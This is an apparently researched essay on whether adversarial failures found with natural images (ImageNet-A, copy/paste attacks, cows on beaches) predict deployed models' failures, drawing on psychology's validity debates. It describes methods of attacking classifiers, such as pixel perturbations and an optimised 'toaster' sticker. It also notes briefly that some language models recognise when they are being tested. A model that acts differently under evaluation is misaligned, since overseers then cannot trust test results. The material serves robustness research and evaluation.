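# Do adversarial failures found with natural content predict how AI models fail after deployment?

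## What is being compared, and what would count as a prediction?

Adversarial testing is the search for inputs that make a machine-learning model fail. Some testers change inputs too slightly for a person to notice. Others look for ordinary content that the model gets wrong, such as an unedited photograph or a plainly worded question. Both methods can find hundreds of errors before a model is released, but researchers disagree about how much those errors reveal about *deployment failures*, the mistakes a model makes in real use.

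An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph and returns a label such as "cow". One way to make it fail is to change the pixel values very slightly. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) did this to GoogLeNet, a neural network that sorts photographs into the categories of ImageNet, a large labelled collection. They shifted each pixel value by .007 on the network's own scale, which corresponds to the smallest bit of an ordinary 8-bit image. GoogLeNet's label changed, although a person could not see the difference between the two images.

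The other way needs no editing. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, gave photographs of cows to Clarifai, a commercial image-labelling service. For a cow in an Alpine pasture, the service returned "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow on a beach, its top five labels described the water, the shore and the absence of people, but none named an animal. For another cow by the sea, the labels included "mammal" but not "cow".

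Both the altered photograph and the beach photograph are *adversarial examples* in the broad sense of inputs that someone chose or altered because a model fails on them. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, adopt a definition that depends on an attacker having supplied the input, whatever it looks like. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, uses a narrower definition that requires the input to resemble an original sample, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) likewise starts from a small change to a real example. The beach photograph does not meet the narrower definition, because it has no original to resemble.

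### Measuring a pixel-level perturbation

The pixel-level case has an exact statement. Let f be the classifier, x an image with correct label y, and ε (epsilon) a limit that the researcher fixes in advance. The attacker looks for a change d such that

size(d) ≤ ε and f(x + d) ≠ y.

A *pixel-level perturbation* is a change d that stays within the limit. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) states the assumption behind the limit, that changes this small do not change the image's true class. Under this assumption, nobody has to inspect the altered image to know its correct label.

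Researchers measure the size of a change in several ways. The L∞ size is the largest change to any single value. The L2 size is the straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. In an image with only four values, raising all four by 2 gives an L∞ size of 2 and an L2 size of √(4 + 4 + 4 + 4) = 4. Raising only one value by 4 gives an L∞ size of 4 and an L2 size of 4. An L2 limit of 4 permits both changes, while an L∞ limit of 2 permits only the first. Recent work such as *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) still uses these measures, along with L0, which counts how many values changed.

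The limits are usually tight. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) tested 204 ImageNet models with L∞ limits of 0.5/255 and 2/255 and L2 limits of 0.1 and 0.5. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an L2 change of 0.5 spread evenly over the 150,528 values in a 224 by 224 colour image moves each value by about a third of one brightness step.

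Changes that small can matter because they all push the model's score in the same direction. Goodfellow and colleagues explain this with a linear model, whose score is a weighted sum of its inputs. Moving every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign raises the score by ε × m × n, where m is the average magnitude of a weight and n is the number of inputs. The L∞ size of the change stays at ε however large n becomes. With ε = 2/255, m = 0.01 and n = 150,528, the score rises by about 12. The effects of random noise of the same size cancel on average, so Goodfellow and colleagues expect it to have almost no effect in many cases. A camera's sensor noise is unlikely to match a change that an attacker finds by search.

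### What "natural" covers

Changing an image's background from a pasture to a beach alters the pixels by more than any small ε allows. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) makes the general point that norm-bounded perturbations cannot model changes in lighting, weather or background. An ε large enough to include such changes would also let the attacker replace the image with a picture of something else, so y would no longer be guaranteed to be the right answer.

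A *naturalistic adversarial finding* is a model's failure on content that occurs, or plausibly could occur, in the world, and that someone selected or combined because the model fails on it. The clearest case is a failure on unedited input. *Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) introduced ImageNet-A, a test set of unedited photographs that a standard classifier, ResNet-50, got wrong. In one example, the network labelled a candle a jack-o'-lantern with 99.94% confidence, though the picture contains no pumpkin or carved face.

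The next kind of test recombines objects from different photographs. In *The Elephant in the Room* (2018), the experimenters cut an object out of one photograph and pasted it into another. An elephant pasted into a living room went undetected in many positions. Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks*, searched for such combinations automatically and found, for example, that inserting a cat into a picture of a photocopier can make a classifier label it "printer". A *copy/paste attack* of this kind is naturalistic to the degree that the resulting scene could happen. A cat on a photocopier is more plausible than an elephant in a living room, but in either case the pasted object may have edges and lighting that would not appear in a real photograph.

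Generated scenes are harder to categorize. *NatADiff* (Collins, French and colleagues, 2025) steers an image generator towards pictures of one class that contain features of another, on the theory that models learn such features as shortcuts. The resulting images are statistically closer to known test errors than those from an earlier steering method. But the generator follows the classifier's gradients, and Collins and colleagues warn that simpler versions of the technique in effect hide a pixel-level perturbation inside a realistic picture. A generated scene belongs with the naturalistic findings only if its visible content causes the error. Photographing a real scene of the same kind would be a good check.

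The sticker in *Adversarial Patch* (Brown, Mané and colleagues, 2017) is a physical object, but it falls outside the naturalistic class because nothing like it turns up in a scene unless someone has run an optimisation and printed the result. The optimisation adjusted the sticker's colours until it raised the score for "toaster" across many images, positions, sizes and rotations. A classifier gave "banana" 97% confidence for a photograph of a banana on a table. With the sticker on the table, it gave "toaster" 99%. The sticker was far more effective at producing that answer than a picture of a real toaster. It isn't a pixel-level perturbation either, because Brown and colleagues put no limit on how far its pixels may depart from the scene they cover.

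### Failures with and without an attacker

A *provoked* failure is one that someone caused on purpose. An *unprovoked* failure arises in ordinary use. Every deployment failure is one or the other, so

P(failure) = P(no attack) × P(failure | ordinary input) + P(attack) × P(failure | attack).

Some invented numbers show how much the setting matters. Suppose a photo-sorting app errs on 2% of ordinary inputs and on 90% of attacks, and one input in 10,000 is an attack. The total failure rate is 2.009%, and fewer than one failure in 200 is provoked. Now give a spam filter the same two error rates but let attackers send half the messages. The total becomes 46%, and attackers cause 98% of it. (The identity counts failures and ignores their cost. One provoked failure may do more damage than a thousand mislabelled holiday pictures.)

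A pixel-level finding helps estimate P(failure | attack), but only for attackers who can set pixel values. It does not measure P(attack). Carlini and colleagues concede that real attackers may have little financial reason to confuse self-driving cars about road signs, a common scenario in the research literature. Pixel-level tests do bear on ordinary use in one way. If a strong attacker cannot find any damaging change within the limit, then no chance disturbance within the limit will cause damage. But this applies only to models that pass the test, and robustness to such perturbations remains largely unsolved, according to *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025).

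Naturalistic findings bear on both conditional terms. They identify ordinary inputs on which a model fails, though not how often those inputs occur. Attackers can also copy these inputs. Hendrycks and colleagues note that anyone who knows which photographs a classifier gets wrong can submit similar ones without calculating gradients. Gilmer and colleagues describe people who stream pay-per-view boxing illegally and evade automated matching by cropping the video or filming a television screen. Viewers can see these changes but tolerate them.

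P(failure | ordinary input) depends on where a model is running, because different settings have different ordinary inputs. A *distribution shift* is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives later. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) treats data as a mixture of domains, such as hospitals, cameras or regions. In one kind of shift, the model receives data from domains that were absent in training, as when a hospital adopts a tumour detector built on other hospitals' slides. In another, the proportions of familiar domains change. In the paper's example of classifying land use from satellite images, accuracy was 55.3% for the Americas and 32.8% for Africa, so moving the same model's workload from one region to the other would change its failure rate even without an attacker.

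Beery and colleagues report both a naturalistic finding and a measured shift. The finding is a single picture of a cow on a beach, which illustrates a failure. They measured the shift in their main experiment, which used wildlife cameras in the American Southwest. They trained a classifier on images from ten locations and tested it on those locations and on nine others. Error was 19% at the familiar locations and 41% at the new ones. Nobody had picked the test images for being hard, so these percentages estimate how often the classifier fails, which a single picture cannot do.

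### Ranking, failure type and rate

A test can predict at least three different things about deployment, and success at one does not bring the others with it.

A *ranking* forecast predicts which of several models will do worse. Confirming it requires test scores for a number of models and separate records of their failures on the same kind of real work. The ranking by test score has to agree with the ranking by failures, and it should agree more closely than a ranking by ordinary test accuracy, which costs less to measure. The forecaster must also specify what is being ranked. Taori and colleagues give the example of one model whose accuracy falls from 80% on standard data to 75% on shifted data, and another whose accuracy falls from 90% to 76%. The first is more robust in their sense because its accuracy falls less, but a buyer would probably want the second, which is still more accurate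 after the shift.

*Failure type* concerns what will go wrong. A forecast of it must be specific, such as "the model will miss cattle on sand", and recorded before release. It is supported if that error then appears in use more often than errors nobody forecast. A forecast that the model will do badly on unusual images is too vague to be proved wrong. Identifying the type also takes more than one photograph, because if a model misses a cow on a beach, the cause could be the beach, the cow's size in the frame, or the light. Beery and colleagues cropped their wildlife images down to the animal, which removed most of the background. Error fell to 8% at familiar locations and 20% at new ones. In *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021), cropping objects out of their scenes likewise improved accuracy by roughly 20 to 30% on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of objects in varied scenes.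 Background matters, but even with most of it removed, the wildlife error was more than twice as high at new locations as at familiar ones, so "unfamiliar background" would have been an incomplete forecast.

A *rate* forecast estimates how often a model will fail, such as three errors per thousand requests. Confirming it requires counting failures in a random sample of real use. Tests that keep only failures cannot supply that rate directly. For example, ResNet-50 scores close to zero on ImageNet-A because the images were selected from those it misclassified.

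The choice of denominator can also change the failure rate a good deal. For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote 544 questions meant to be easy for people, such as counting the coffee mugs that have no steam rising from them, and kept questions that at least one model in a panel had got wrong. The five best of 18 current models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also grouped closely related questions into families of four and calculated how often a model would be right on all 16 attempts at a family, four per question. The average for those five models fell to 85.8%. The failure rate is therefore about 3% per answer or 14% per family, and a company that runs a task thousands of times a day may care more about the larger figure. Neither figure measures how often users see errors, because users' questions are not filtered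 for failure as these were. The results are more useful as evidence about the type of failure, since 73% of the wrong answers came from visual perception.

### The case for each kind of test

The argument for natural content is that it resembles the inputs that cause real failures. Casper and colleagues hold that these failures often come from unusual natural features or combinations of them, and that synthetic patterns are a different kind of input. Collins and colleagues similarly argue that small perturbations do not reflect the errors models make in real settings. There is also evidence that different networks share the natural errors. DenseNet-121, which was not used to select the images in ImageNet-A, classified only about 2% of them correctly, while ordinary classifiers get more than 90% right on usual photographs of the same categories. Hendrycks and colleagues' examples suggest that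 models learn shortcuts from their training data, such as using snow to identify shovels, and a new model trained on similar data may well learn the same ones. This is a good reason to expect findings from natural content to predict types of failure, but a weaker reason to expect them to predict failure rates, since a photograph can be entirely natural and still very rare.

Defenders of pixel-level tests are mostly after something else. Carlini and colleagues define robustness by the worst loss an attacker can cause within the limit, averaged over inputs:

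E[ max over x′ within ε of x of L(f(x′), y) ],

where L measures how wrong the output is. A failure rate in use has no "max" in it. The two quantities answer different questions, and for a system under attack the worst case may be the one that counts. Random testing is poor at finding it. If a system fails once in a billion tries, a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of catching the fault, whereas a deliberate search might go straight to it. The exact limit also lets researchers compare defences on equal terms and prove some of them wrong. NIST gives a similar reason for studying attackers who have full knowledge of a system, although it regards attacks without such knowledge as the more practical ones.

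Carlini and colleagues accept that the small-perturbation setting is "highly limited", but argue that a model which fails there will almost certainly fail against freer, more realistic attackers. This argument is persuasive for an attacker who can edit the file but less so for one who has to work through a camera, and it does not apply to unprovoked failures. Rando and colleagues call robustness within the perturbation limit, ε, necessary but not sufficient. They add that the approach is hard to extend to language models because a harmful answer is harmful whatever the prompt was. An attacker therefore has no reason to stay close to any particular starting text, and researchers have not agreed on a counterpart to ε.

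## What does psychology say about carrying a test result into the world?

Much of the case for natural content rests on the idea that a test should predict a model's failures better if it resembles the model's future work. Psychologists have argued about this kind of inference since the 1940s, because they too want to generalize from a few contrived situations to all others. Several of them concluded that resemblance was the wrong thing to worry about.

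An invented case will help compare their answers. A city uses a classifier that reports whether a street photograph shows anyone on a pedestrian crossing. It gives the right answer for a photograph of a woman halfway across. A tester then pastes a picture of a sofa onto the pavement nearby, without covering the woman, and the classifier reports an empty crossing. Sofas do turn up on pavements, so this copy/paste attack has produced a naturalistic adversarial finding. What may the city conclude about its streets?

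### Sampling situations as well as people

Egon Brunswik, a psychologist at Berkeley, would have asked how the tester chose that street and that sofa. His principle of *representative design* requires experimenters to sample test situations from the situations they want to generalise to. *Representative Design* (Hammond, 1998) explains that results extend only to the circumstances or objects that the experimenter has sampled. In 1943, Brunswik complained that psychologists kept a "double standard" by accepting this rule for people but ignoring it for everything else in the experiment.

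Hammond's example is research on how well people judge one another's character. Researchers recruited 50 to several hundred subjects as judges, but too often gave them only one person to judge. They then reported the results as facts about judging people in general.

Some arithmetic shows what this costs. Suppose a tester runs m classifiers on s street scenes and averages the failure rate. If both are random samples and their effects simply add up, the standard error of that average is roughly

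√(C²/m + S²/s),

where C is the standard deviation of failure rates between classifiers and S the standard deviation between scenes. Let C be 10 percentage points and S be 20. Running 200 classifiers on one scene gives a standard error of 20 points, and adding another thousand classifiers would barely change it. Spreading the same 200 runs over 10 classifiers and 20 scenes brings it down to about 5.5 points. The sofa picture is in a worse position than a random sample of one, because the tester kept it for the very reason that the classifier failed on it.

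Brunswik also cared about how reliable the cues in a test were. In the rat mazes of the 1930s, one path always led to a reward and the other never did. Natural cues are rarely that reliable, so in a 1939 experiment he made the reward probabilistic and found a threshold at which the uncertainty affected learning. Lining the older mazes with real soil and grass would have made them look more natural, but the rewards would still have been too predictable.

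Brunswik called the reliability of a cue its "ecological validity". According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, he meant the correlation between information that reaches the senses and the object in the world that it indicates. A classifier trained on general photographs might treat furniture as a sign of an indoor scene. That cue has high ecological validity, so relying on it will usually give the right answer. A tester who pastes a sofa into a street scene breaks the usual correlation between furniture and indoor scenes.

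Hammond writes that the meaning of "ecological validity" changed about 25 years before his essay, when people began using it to mean that a result would hold outside the laboratory. They usually justified this claim by saying that the set-up resembled the "real world". He thought this usage corrupted two ideas. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science objects less to words changing their meaning, but it describes researchers using the term as a "checkbox" for their own work and a "cudgel" against other people's.

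Under Brunswik's rule, a test item can look entirely natural and still be unrepresentative. Suppose the tester had searched a million unedited street photographs for one in which a real sofa hid the woman from the classifier. The picture would be realistic, but it wouldn't show how often such failures happen. The same is true of the photographs in ImageNet-A. An artificial test can also be representative. Hammond welcomed simulation, such as replaying recorded radar displays to weather forecasters, as a way to present the right conditions. Crude computer-generated streets that contained abandoned sofas as often as real streets do would be more representative, on that one variable, than a folder of striking photographs.

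A city can sample situations for a camera already in use by drawing frames at random from its recordings. Before release there are no recordings, so the tester has to decide which variables to sample on. Critics objected that nobody can sample situations, and Hammond answered that choosing the variables takes a theory of the environment that names those which would change the result if the experimenter ignored them. Weather and time of day are easy to guess, but nobody is likely to list abandoned furniture until a classifier fails on it. A search for failures may therefore improve a later sample, even though it is not a sample itself.

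### Arguing from one case to another

Another tradition, begun by the psychologist Donald Campbell, starts from a causal claim, in this case that the sofa made the classifier miss the woman. Shadish, Cook and Campbell (2002), in *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Generalized Causal Inference*, treat *external validity* as the question of whether such a relationship holds when the units, treatments, outcomes or settings vary. Units are usually people, but here they are classifiers.

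| | In the test | Where the city would like to apply it |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | one version of one classifier | next year's version, or a rival product |
| Treatment | a pasted picture of a sofa | a real sofa, a mattress, a skip |
| Outcome | a wrong answer for one image | a pedestrian missed over several seconds of video |
| Setting | one street at noon | other streets, at dusk or in rain |

The finding could hold on other streets but not in the next version of the software. Generalising can also mean going from one group to a separate one, rather than from a narrow group to a broader one that includes it. Shadish and colleagues imagine a reader who knows how a preschool programme affected the reading scores of poor African American children in Memphis and wants to know whether a similar programme would raise the mathematics scores of poor Hispanic children in Dallas.

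*Construct validity* is the separate question of what the treatment was an example of. In a Montreal hospital, nurses gave patients awaiting surgery a short course that combined facts about the operation with a tour of the building. If the facts helped recovery and the tour did not, "patient education" is too broad a label for what worked. The pasted sofa raises the same problem, because pasting also adds hard edges and a shadow that falls the wrong way. If those caused the error, the test has not revealed a flaw in how the classifier handles sofas.

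Shadish and colleagues recommend random sampling wherever it is feasible, but find that experimenters very rarely manage it, especially for treatments and settings. They argue that without it, scientists rely on five principles to generalise a result from one case to another. Some of these principles favour natural content, while others can favour a probe that looks completely unnatural.

The most obvious principle is surface similarity, by which the pasted sofa is a better guide to street failures than a pixel-level perturbation, and a photograph of a real sofa is better still. Shadish and colleagues call similarity the weakest alternative to random selection, but suspect that most experimental work depends on it. In their example, an experimenter who wants to learn about American women recruits whoever is available, and all the recruits turn out to be college students under about 30. They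 are all plainly women, but they don't represent American women well.

Ruling out irrelevancies means showing that some differences do not matter. The tester can change the sofa's colour, or move it to the other side of the road, and see whether the model still misses the woman. Natural content is valuable here because real streets vary in many ways at once, including ways the tester has not thought of.

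Making discriminations means finding where an effect stops. The tester might cut a sofa-shaped piece of pavement from another photograph and paste that in, which keeps the hard edges but removes the sofa. If the classifier misses the woman again, the edges are a likely cause. The picture doesn't resemble anything the city cares about, but it separates two explanations, the sofa and the pasted edges, that a hundred more pasted sofas could not separate.

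Interpolation and extrapolation need a scale. If a tester measures failures with sofas that fill 5%, 10%, 20% and 30% of the frame, they can guess fairly safely what happens at 15%, but not at 60%. Such a series is easy to produce with composites, whereas photographers have to take whatever sofas they find. An artificial probe helps with interpolation only if the real case falls within the range it covers. Pixel-level tests have a scale too, the limit ε, but a real sofa lies far beyond the values they cover.

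The remaining principle is causal explanation, and it may matter most for forecasts. Shadish and colleagues point out that most causes work only under certain conditions. A dropped match, for example, starts a forest fire if the leaves are dry and the match stays alight long enough. They also describe Endostatin, a drug that a Boston team reported in the 1990s could shrink tumours. Other laboratories could not reproduce the effect, even with supplies shipped from Boston, until their scientists travelled there and learned how to store, handle and inject the drug. Perhaps the sofa hides the woman only when the sun is low and the camera is high. If so, a tester who knows only that "sofas cause failures" will predict failures in streets where none occur, and may miss a mattress that causes the same failure. Finding the mechanism usually requires controlled and rather unnatural pictures.

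### What can happen and what does

In *In Defense of External Invalidity*, Mook (1983) objected to the demand that experiments be realistic. He argued that many experimenters want to test what a theory predicts will happen in the laboratory, or to show that something can happen even if it rarely does, and do not mean their set-up to represent the world. If the classifier's maker had promised that it always detects a pedestrian in full view, whatever else is in the picture, a single miss after a sofa was pasted in would disprove the promise. Mook added that artificial conditions sometimes strengthen a generalisation. For example, a classifier that misses the woman in a sharp image taken at noon will probably do no better with a blurred one taken at dusk.

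Chow (1987) argued in *Science, Ecological Validity and Experimentation* that Mook had conceded too much, and that resemblance can make a test worse. Suppose someone finds a freeway wet and wonders whether it rained or somebody washed the road. Wet streets in the next town resemble the wet freeway, but either rain or washing could explain them too. Wet leaves at the top of a ten-metre tree look nothing like a freeway, but they are much stronger evidence of rain.

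The same reasoning applies at the crossing. The classifier may have missed the woman because furniture suggests an indoor scene, or because any large object draws its answer away from smaller ones. Both explanations predict another miss with a different sofa on a different street, but only the second predicts one with a plain grey block of the same size. If the block has no effect, that suggests the tester should worry about other furniture rather than large objects in general. The less natural picture could therefore be more useful for predicting the type of failure.

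This argument gives much less support to claims about the failure rate. Chow contrasts theory-testing with what he calls, following Mook, the agricultural model of experimentation. A farmer wants to know whether a particular fertiliser will raise the yield, so the soil and seed in the trial should resemble those on the farm. A city buying a classifier is much closer to the farmer than to the theorist. It has no theory of vision to test, and it learns little from being shown that an error can happen, because nearly any error can.

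### How often laboratory results have carried over

Anderson, Lindsay and Bushman (1999), in *Research in the Psychological Laboratory*, collected 38 pairs of effect sizes from 21 meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies. Each pair gave the average effect for one topic in the laboratory and in the field. The laboratory and field effects correlated at r = .73, where 1 is a perfect positive correlation. They concluded that laboratory research had mostly found truths rather than trivialities. Some pairs still differed sharply. In university studies, ingratiating behaviour improved people's evaluations by 0.38 standard deviations, but in field studies the figure was −0.07.

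Mitchell (2012), in *Revisiting Truth or Triviality*, repeated the exercise with 217 comparisons from 82 meta-analyses. The overall correlation was .71 without one extreme pair and .64 with it. In 30 of 215 comparisons, or 14%, the effect ran in opposite directions in the laboratory and the field. The average concealed large differences:

| Comparisons in Mitchell's data | Laboratory–field correlation | Share that changed direction |
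|---|---|---|
| Industrial–organisational psychology | .89 | 2.8% |
| Social psychology | .53 | 26.3% |
| Small laboratory effects | .47 | 22.7% |
| Medium laboratory effects | .56 | 6.1% |
| Large laboratory effects | .83 | 2.6% |

Without industrial–organisational psychology, the study of people at work, the overall correlation fell to .55. Social psychologists had studied more small effects, but this explains only part of the gap between the two disciplines. Even among small effects, the correlation was .53 for work psychology and .30 for social psychology. But on leadership, social psychology's laboratory results predicted field results better than work psychology's did, though Mitchell had only 7 and 10 pairs to compare.

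A correlation of .71 is good evidence that topics with larger effects in the laboratory also tend to have larger effects in the field. It is much poorer evidence about the size of those effects, because multiplying every laboratory figure by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, leaves the correlation unchanged. If three laboratory effects are .2, .4 and .6 and the matching field effects are .1, .2 and .3, the correlation is a perfect 1, although each laboratory effect is twice the matching field effect. In Mitchell's data, the laboratory and field effects differed by only .01 on average, but the differences had a standard deviation of .18, so a laboratory result typically missed the field result by about as much as the average effect, which was .17.

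Economists have met the same difficulty. In *The External Validity of Laboratory Experiments*, Kessler and Vesterlund emphasize qualitative results over quantitative ones, which amounts to asking whether the direction of an effect persists. This is less to expect than the same size of effect, but with one reversal in seven, it can't safely be assumed either. At the crossing, the effect might reverse because real sofas on pavements often have people carrying them, and a group of people is easier to detect than one person.

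Nobody can tell from the average whether a particular finding will hold up outside the laboratory. Fradera (2012), in *How do occupational psychology lab experiments hold up in the real world?*, made this point about work psychology, the field with the best record. Mitchell said in the Association for Psychological Science's *Great Results in the Psych Lab* that external validity is something "you have to take finding by finding, setting by setting". The record may also make laboratory findings look more reliable than they are, because a topic gets a meta-analysis only after many researchers have worked on it. Anderson and colleagues acknowledged that such topics would usually be the successful ones, and the sofa example has no comparable body of research.

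### Subjects who know they are in a test

All of this assumes that subjects behave in a test as they would elsewhere. Orne (1962) doubted this in *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment*, which opens with a 1908 remark that subjects cheerfully report whatever the investigator is most eager to find. *Demand characteristics* are the cues from which a subject can guess what the experimenter expects. Orne (1979) later wrote in *This Week's Citation Classic* that the subject is "not merely a passive responder to stimuli but an active ...". For the guess to distort a result, the subject must notice the cue, want to act on it and be able to. Sampling representative situations does not prevent this, because a subject in a typical situation can still know that somebody is watching.

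The crossing classifier is unlikely to react to being tested, because it computes an answer from an image and has no information about who supplied the image or why. (Some language models do recognise tests, and researchers have measured this evaluation awareness.) The classifier's developers do react to its test results. If the city complains about the sofa, they may add sofas to the training data, and the next version will pass the sofa test but still have trouble with mattresses.

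### Validity theory for benchmarks

That kind of adjustment is one of the problems that philosophers of science have begun to treat with psychology's tools. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, apply *validity theory*, which psychologists developed to justify conclusions from intelligence and school tests, to machine-learning benchmarks. They write the basic form as

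M(F) ∧ A → I.

M(F) stands for the measured scores of a set of models F, and I for the conclusion someone wants to draw from them. A is the list of assumptions that must hold for the scores to support the conclusion, and it gets longer as the conclusion gets more ambitious.

The narrowest conclusion, which they call generalisation, is that a model's average error on the test estimates its expected error on fresh data of the same kind. This inference is sound if the test data are independent of the model, randomly sampled from one distribution, and numerous enough. The sofa picture meets none of these conditions. The tester picked it by looking at the model's answers, it is not a random draw from the city's streets, and there is only one. Collecting a thousand failures in the same way would fix only the sample size, even if every picture looked natural.

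Extrapolating a score to other benchmarks requires evidence that scores stay similar when the data and the measure change. A claim about a whole task, such as image classification, also requires that the benchmark capture what matters about the task. Deciding whether to act on a score requires weighing the consequences of the action. If missing a pedestrian is bad enough, the city might sensibly delay a purchase over a failure even without knowing how often it occurs.

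Freiesleben and Zezulka apply this scheme to ImageNet and find good support for claims about which models are better, but poor support for expecting the same error rates elsewhere. The psychologists' record is similar, in that the order of results carried over better than their size. Rankings are not always stable, though. In the Fragile Families Challenge, 160 submitted models predicted outcomes such as school grades for 15-year-olds in a survey of about 4,200 families. When researchers resampled the evaluation data, the best model for grades changed more than half the time.

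König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, apply the Campbell tradition's categories to experiments on large models, where the real experiment is often too expensive and researchers run a cheaper substitute. One of their examples is private text leaking out of a model. A large model typically sees a given text once during its main training and may soon forget it. To study leakage cheaply, researchers often train a finished model on the text several times, which tends to exaggerate the leak. König and colleagues class this as a failure of construct validity, because the substitute is a different treatment. Similarly, if a pasted sofa is a bad substitute for a real one, repeating the test in fifty streets will not expose the mistake, and someone has to run the test with a real sofa on a pavement.

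### Where the analogy is weak

Freiesleben and Zezulka favour borrowing psychologists' methods, but they agree with critics that researchers should not simply give human tests to language models, since it remains unclear whether anything inside the models is comparable to human cognition. Some of the differences between people and models make the crossing classifier easier to test. Shadish and colleagues define an effect as the difference between what happened to people who had a treatment and what would have happened to the same people without it. Nobody can observe this difference in people, because an infant, for example, cannot both follow a special diet and not follow it, so psychologists need random assignment to approximate it. A tester can give the classifier the same photograph with and without the sofa, and if the software is fixed and deterministic, the difference in its answers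 is the effect. Nearly all the tester's remaining doubt is about construct and external validity.

Units also differ between psychology and AI. Every copy of the same classifier version gives the same answer to the same input, so a finding from one installation holds at another if the cameras deliver the same image. It is harder to judge whether the finding holds for other products, because classifiers on the market are not a random sample from any population, and many share training data or designs. If twenty classifiers make the same mistake, that may be weaker evidence about a twenty-first than the same result in twenty independently recruited people would be about another person.

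The analogy is weakest in how testers find their cases. Large laboratory effects carried over best in Mitchell's data, but those effects were averages over many subjects and studies, whereas an adversarial finding is an extreme that somebody picked out of many attempts. A dramatic failure, such as a woman in plain view going undetected, may therefore not recur in the street. Suppose a tester photographs 10,000 real arrangements of furniture near crossings, once each, and the classifier fails on 500. It may fail every time on 5% of the arrangements, or it may fail on every arrangement in one photograph out of 20, depending on chance differences in angle and light. The 500 pictures would look equally alarming in both cases. If the tester photographed those 500 arrangements again, the classifier would fail on all of them in the first case and on about 25 in the second.

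## How are failures found with natural content?

A tester looking for failures with natural content can search through existing photographs, paste part of one photograph into another, or create new scenes with an image generator. The tester then usually discards the images the model handles correctly. How the remaining failures can be used depends on the rule for selecting them.

### Filtering photographs

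*Adversarial filtering* means building a test set by keeping only the items that a particular model gets wrong. To make ImageNet-A, Hendrycks and colleagues first chose 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 categories so that confusing any two would be a serious error. Mistaking a Persian cat for a candle, for example, is worse than mistaking a Norwich terrier for a Norfolk terrier. They then downloaded photographs of those categories from iNaturalist, Flickr and DuckDuckGo, relying on users' labels and tags.

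The researchers used two versions of ResNet-50 to classify ten crops of every photograph. They deleted the photograph if either network classified a crop correctly or gave the correct category more than 15% confidence. Some confusions, such as Persian cat with lynx, came up too often, so the researchers limited each one to 15 appearances in the shortlist. They then checked the shortlist by hand and kept valid, good-quality pictures that showed only one category. Of 81,413 downloaded dragonfly pictures, 8,925 passed a basic filter, 1,452 reached the shortlist and 80 were in the final set. ImageNet-A has 7,500 images across all categories.

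Although the photographs are natural, they cannot be used to calculate a failure rate, because the set keeps only failures. They also cannot be used to find which wrong answers ResNet-50 gives most often, because the shortlist was capped at 15 photographs per confusion. If the network had mistaken Persian cats for lynxes a thousand times and for candles 15 times, each confusion would have had 15 places on the shortlist.

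Hendrycks and colleagues looked at tens of thousands of candidate images and suggest several causes of failure. Networks seem to rely too much on colour and texture, as when one labelled a black and white dragonfly a skunk. They also associate backgrounds with objects, such as wood with nails, hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds, and leafy branches with capuchin monkeys. They apply some categories too broadly, labelling shadows as sundials. Small changes in a scene can also greatly change the answer. For different frames of a swimming alligator, the answers included a cliff, a lynx and a fox squirrel.

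Most of these explanations come from inspection, but the researchers tested the one about texture by training a network on images with the textures of paintings, which make texture a poor guide to the object. Accuracy on ImageNet-A rose only from 1.31% to 2.09%. However, accuracy on ordinary photographs of the same categories fell from 89% to 66%, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of texture. Training against pixel-level perturbations helped little more. The strongest version reached 2.69% on ImageNet-A and lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs by about seven points, whereas using larger networks brought some designs above 9% on ImageNet-A.

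### Choosing rare cases without a filter

Mayer, Kalinowski and colleagues (2025), in *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney*, applied the idea of natural adversarial examples to medicine but left out the filter. They searched public repositories for images of unusual anatomy, such as a horseshoe kidney (two kidneys joined at the bottom) or situs inversus (organs in a mirror image of their usual arrangement). They matched each image with one of typical anatomy and asked the same simple question about both, such as how many kidneys there are. The 200 images, half of them typical, include X-rays, ultrasound scans and photographs.

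Twenty-five vision-language models, which take an image and a question and answer in words, averaged 71% accuracy on typical anatomy and 28% on atypical anatomy. GPT-5, a 2025 model, had the best atypical score at 44%, down from 80% on typical anatomy. Three medical students went from 91% to 83%. When a patient had a single fused kidney, the models answered "two" in 96% of cases, and when a hand had extra fingers, they answered "five" in 74%. Warning eight models that the anatomy might be unusual improved accuracy by 4 to 14 points for seven of them, but did not close the gap for any.

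Unlike ResNet-50's low score on ImageNet-A, the low score here does not result from selecting images that a model got wrong. The matched images also provide a comparison that ImageNet-A lacks. Together, the selection method and the comparison support a specific prediction about the type of failure, that a model will report the usual anatomy when the patient's is unusual. The effect on the overall failure rate may be small. Horseshoe kidneys occur in roughly one person in 500, so always getting them wrong would add only about 0.2 percentage points to a model's error rate when counting kidneys in the general population.

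The forecast also depends on the model's task. Mayer and colleagues wrote a small set of questions about clinical decisions that depend on the anatomy, and the three models they tried did better on the atypical images than on the typical ones. The models tended to pick the more cautious option, which was right for atypical anatomy and wrong for typical anatomy. If the same pattern held in clinics, most of the errors would affect patients with typical anatomy. The test was exploratory and its wording may have affected the answers, but it shows how a failure in perception can disappear, or even reverse, in the decision that follows.

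### Keeping a question after a single mistake

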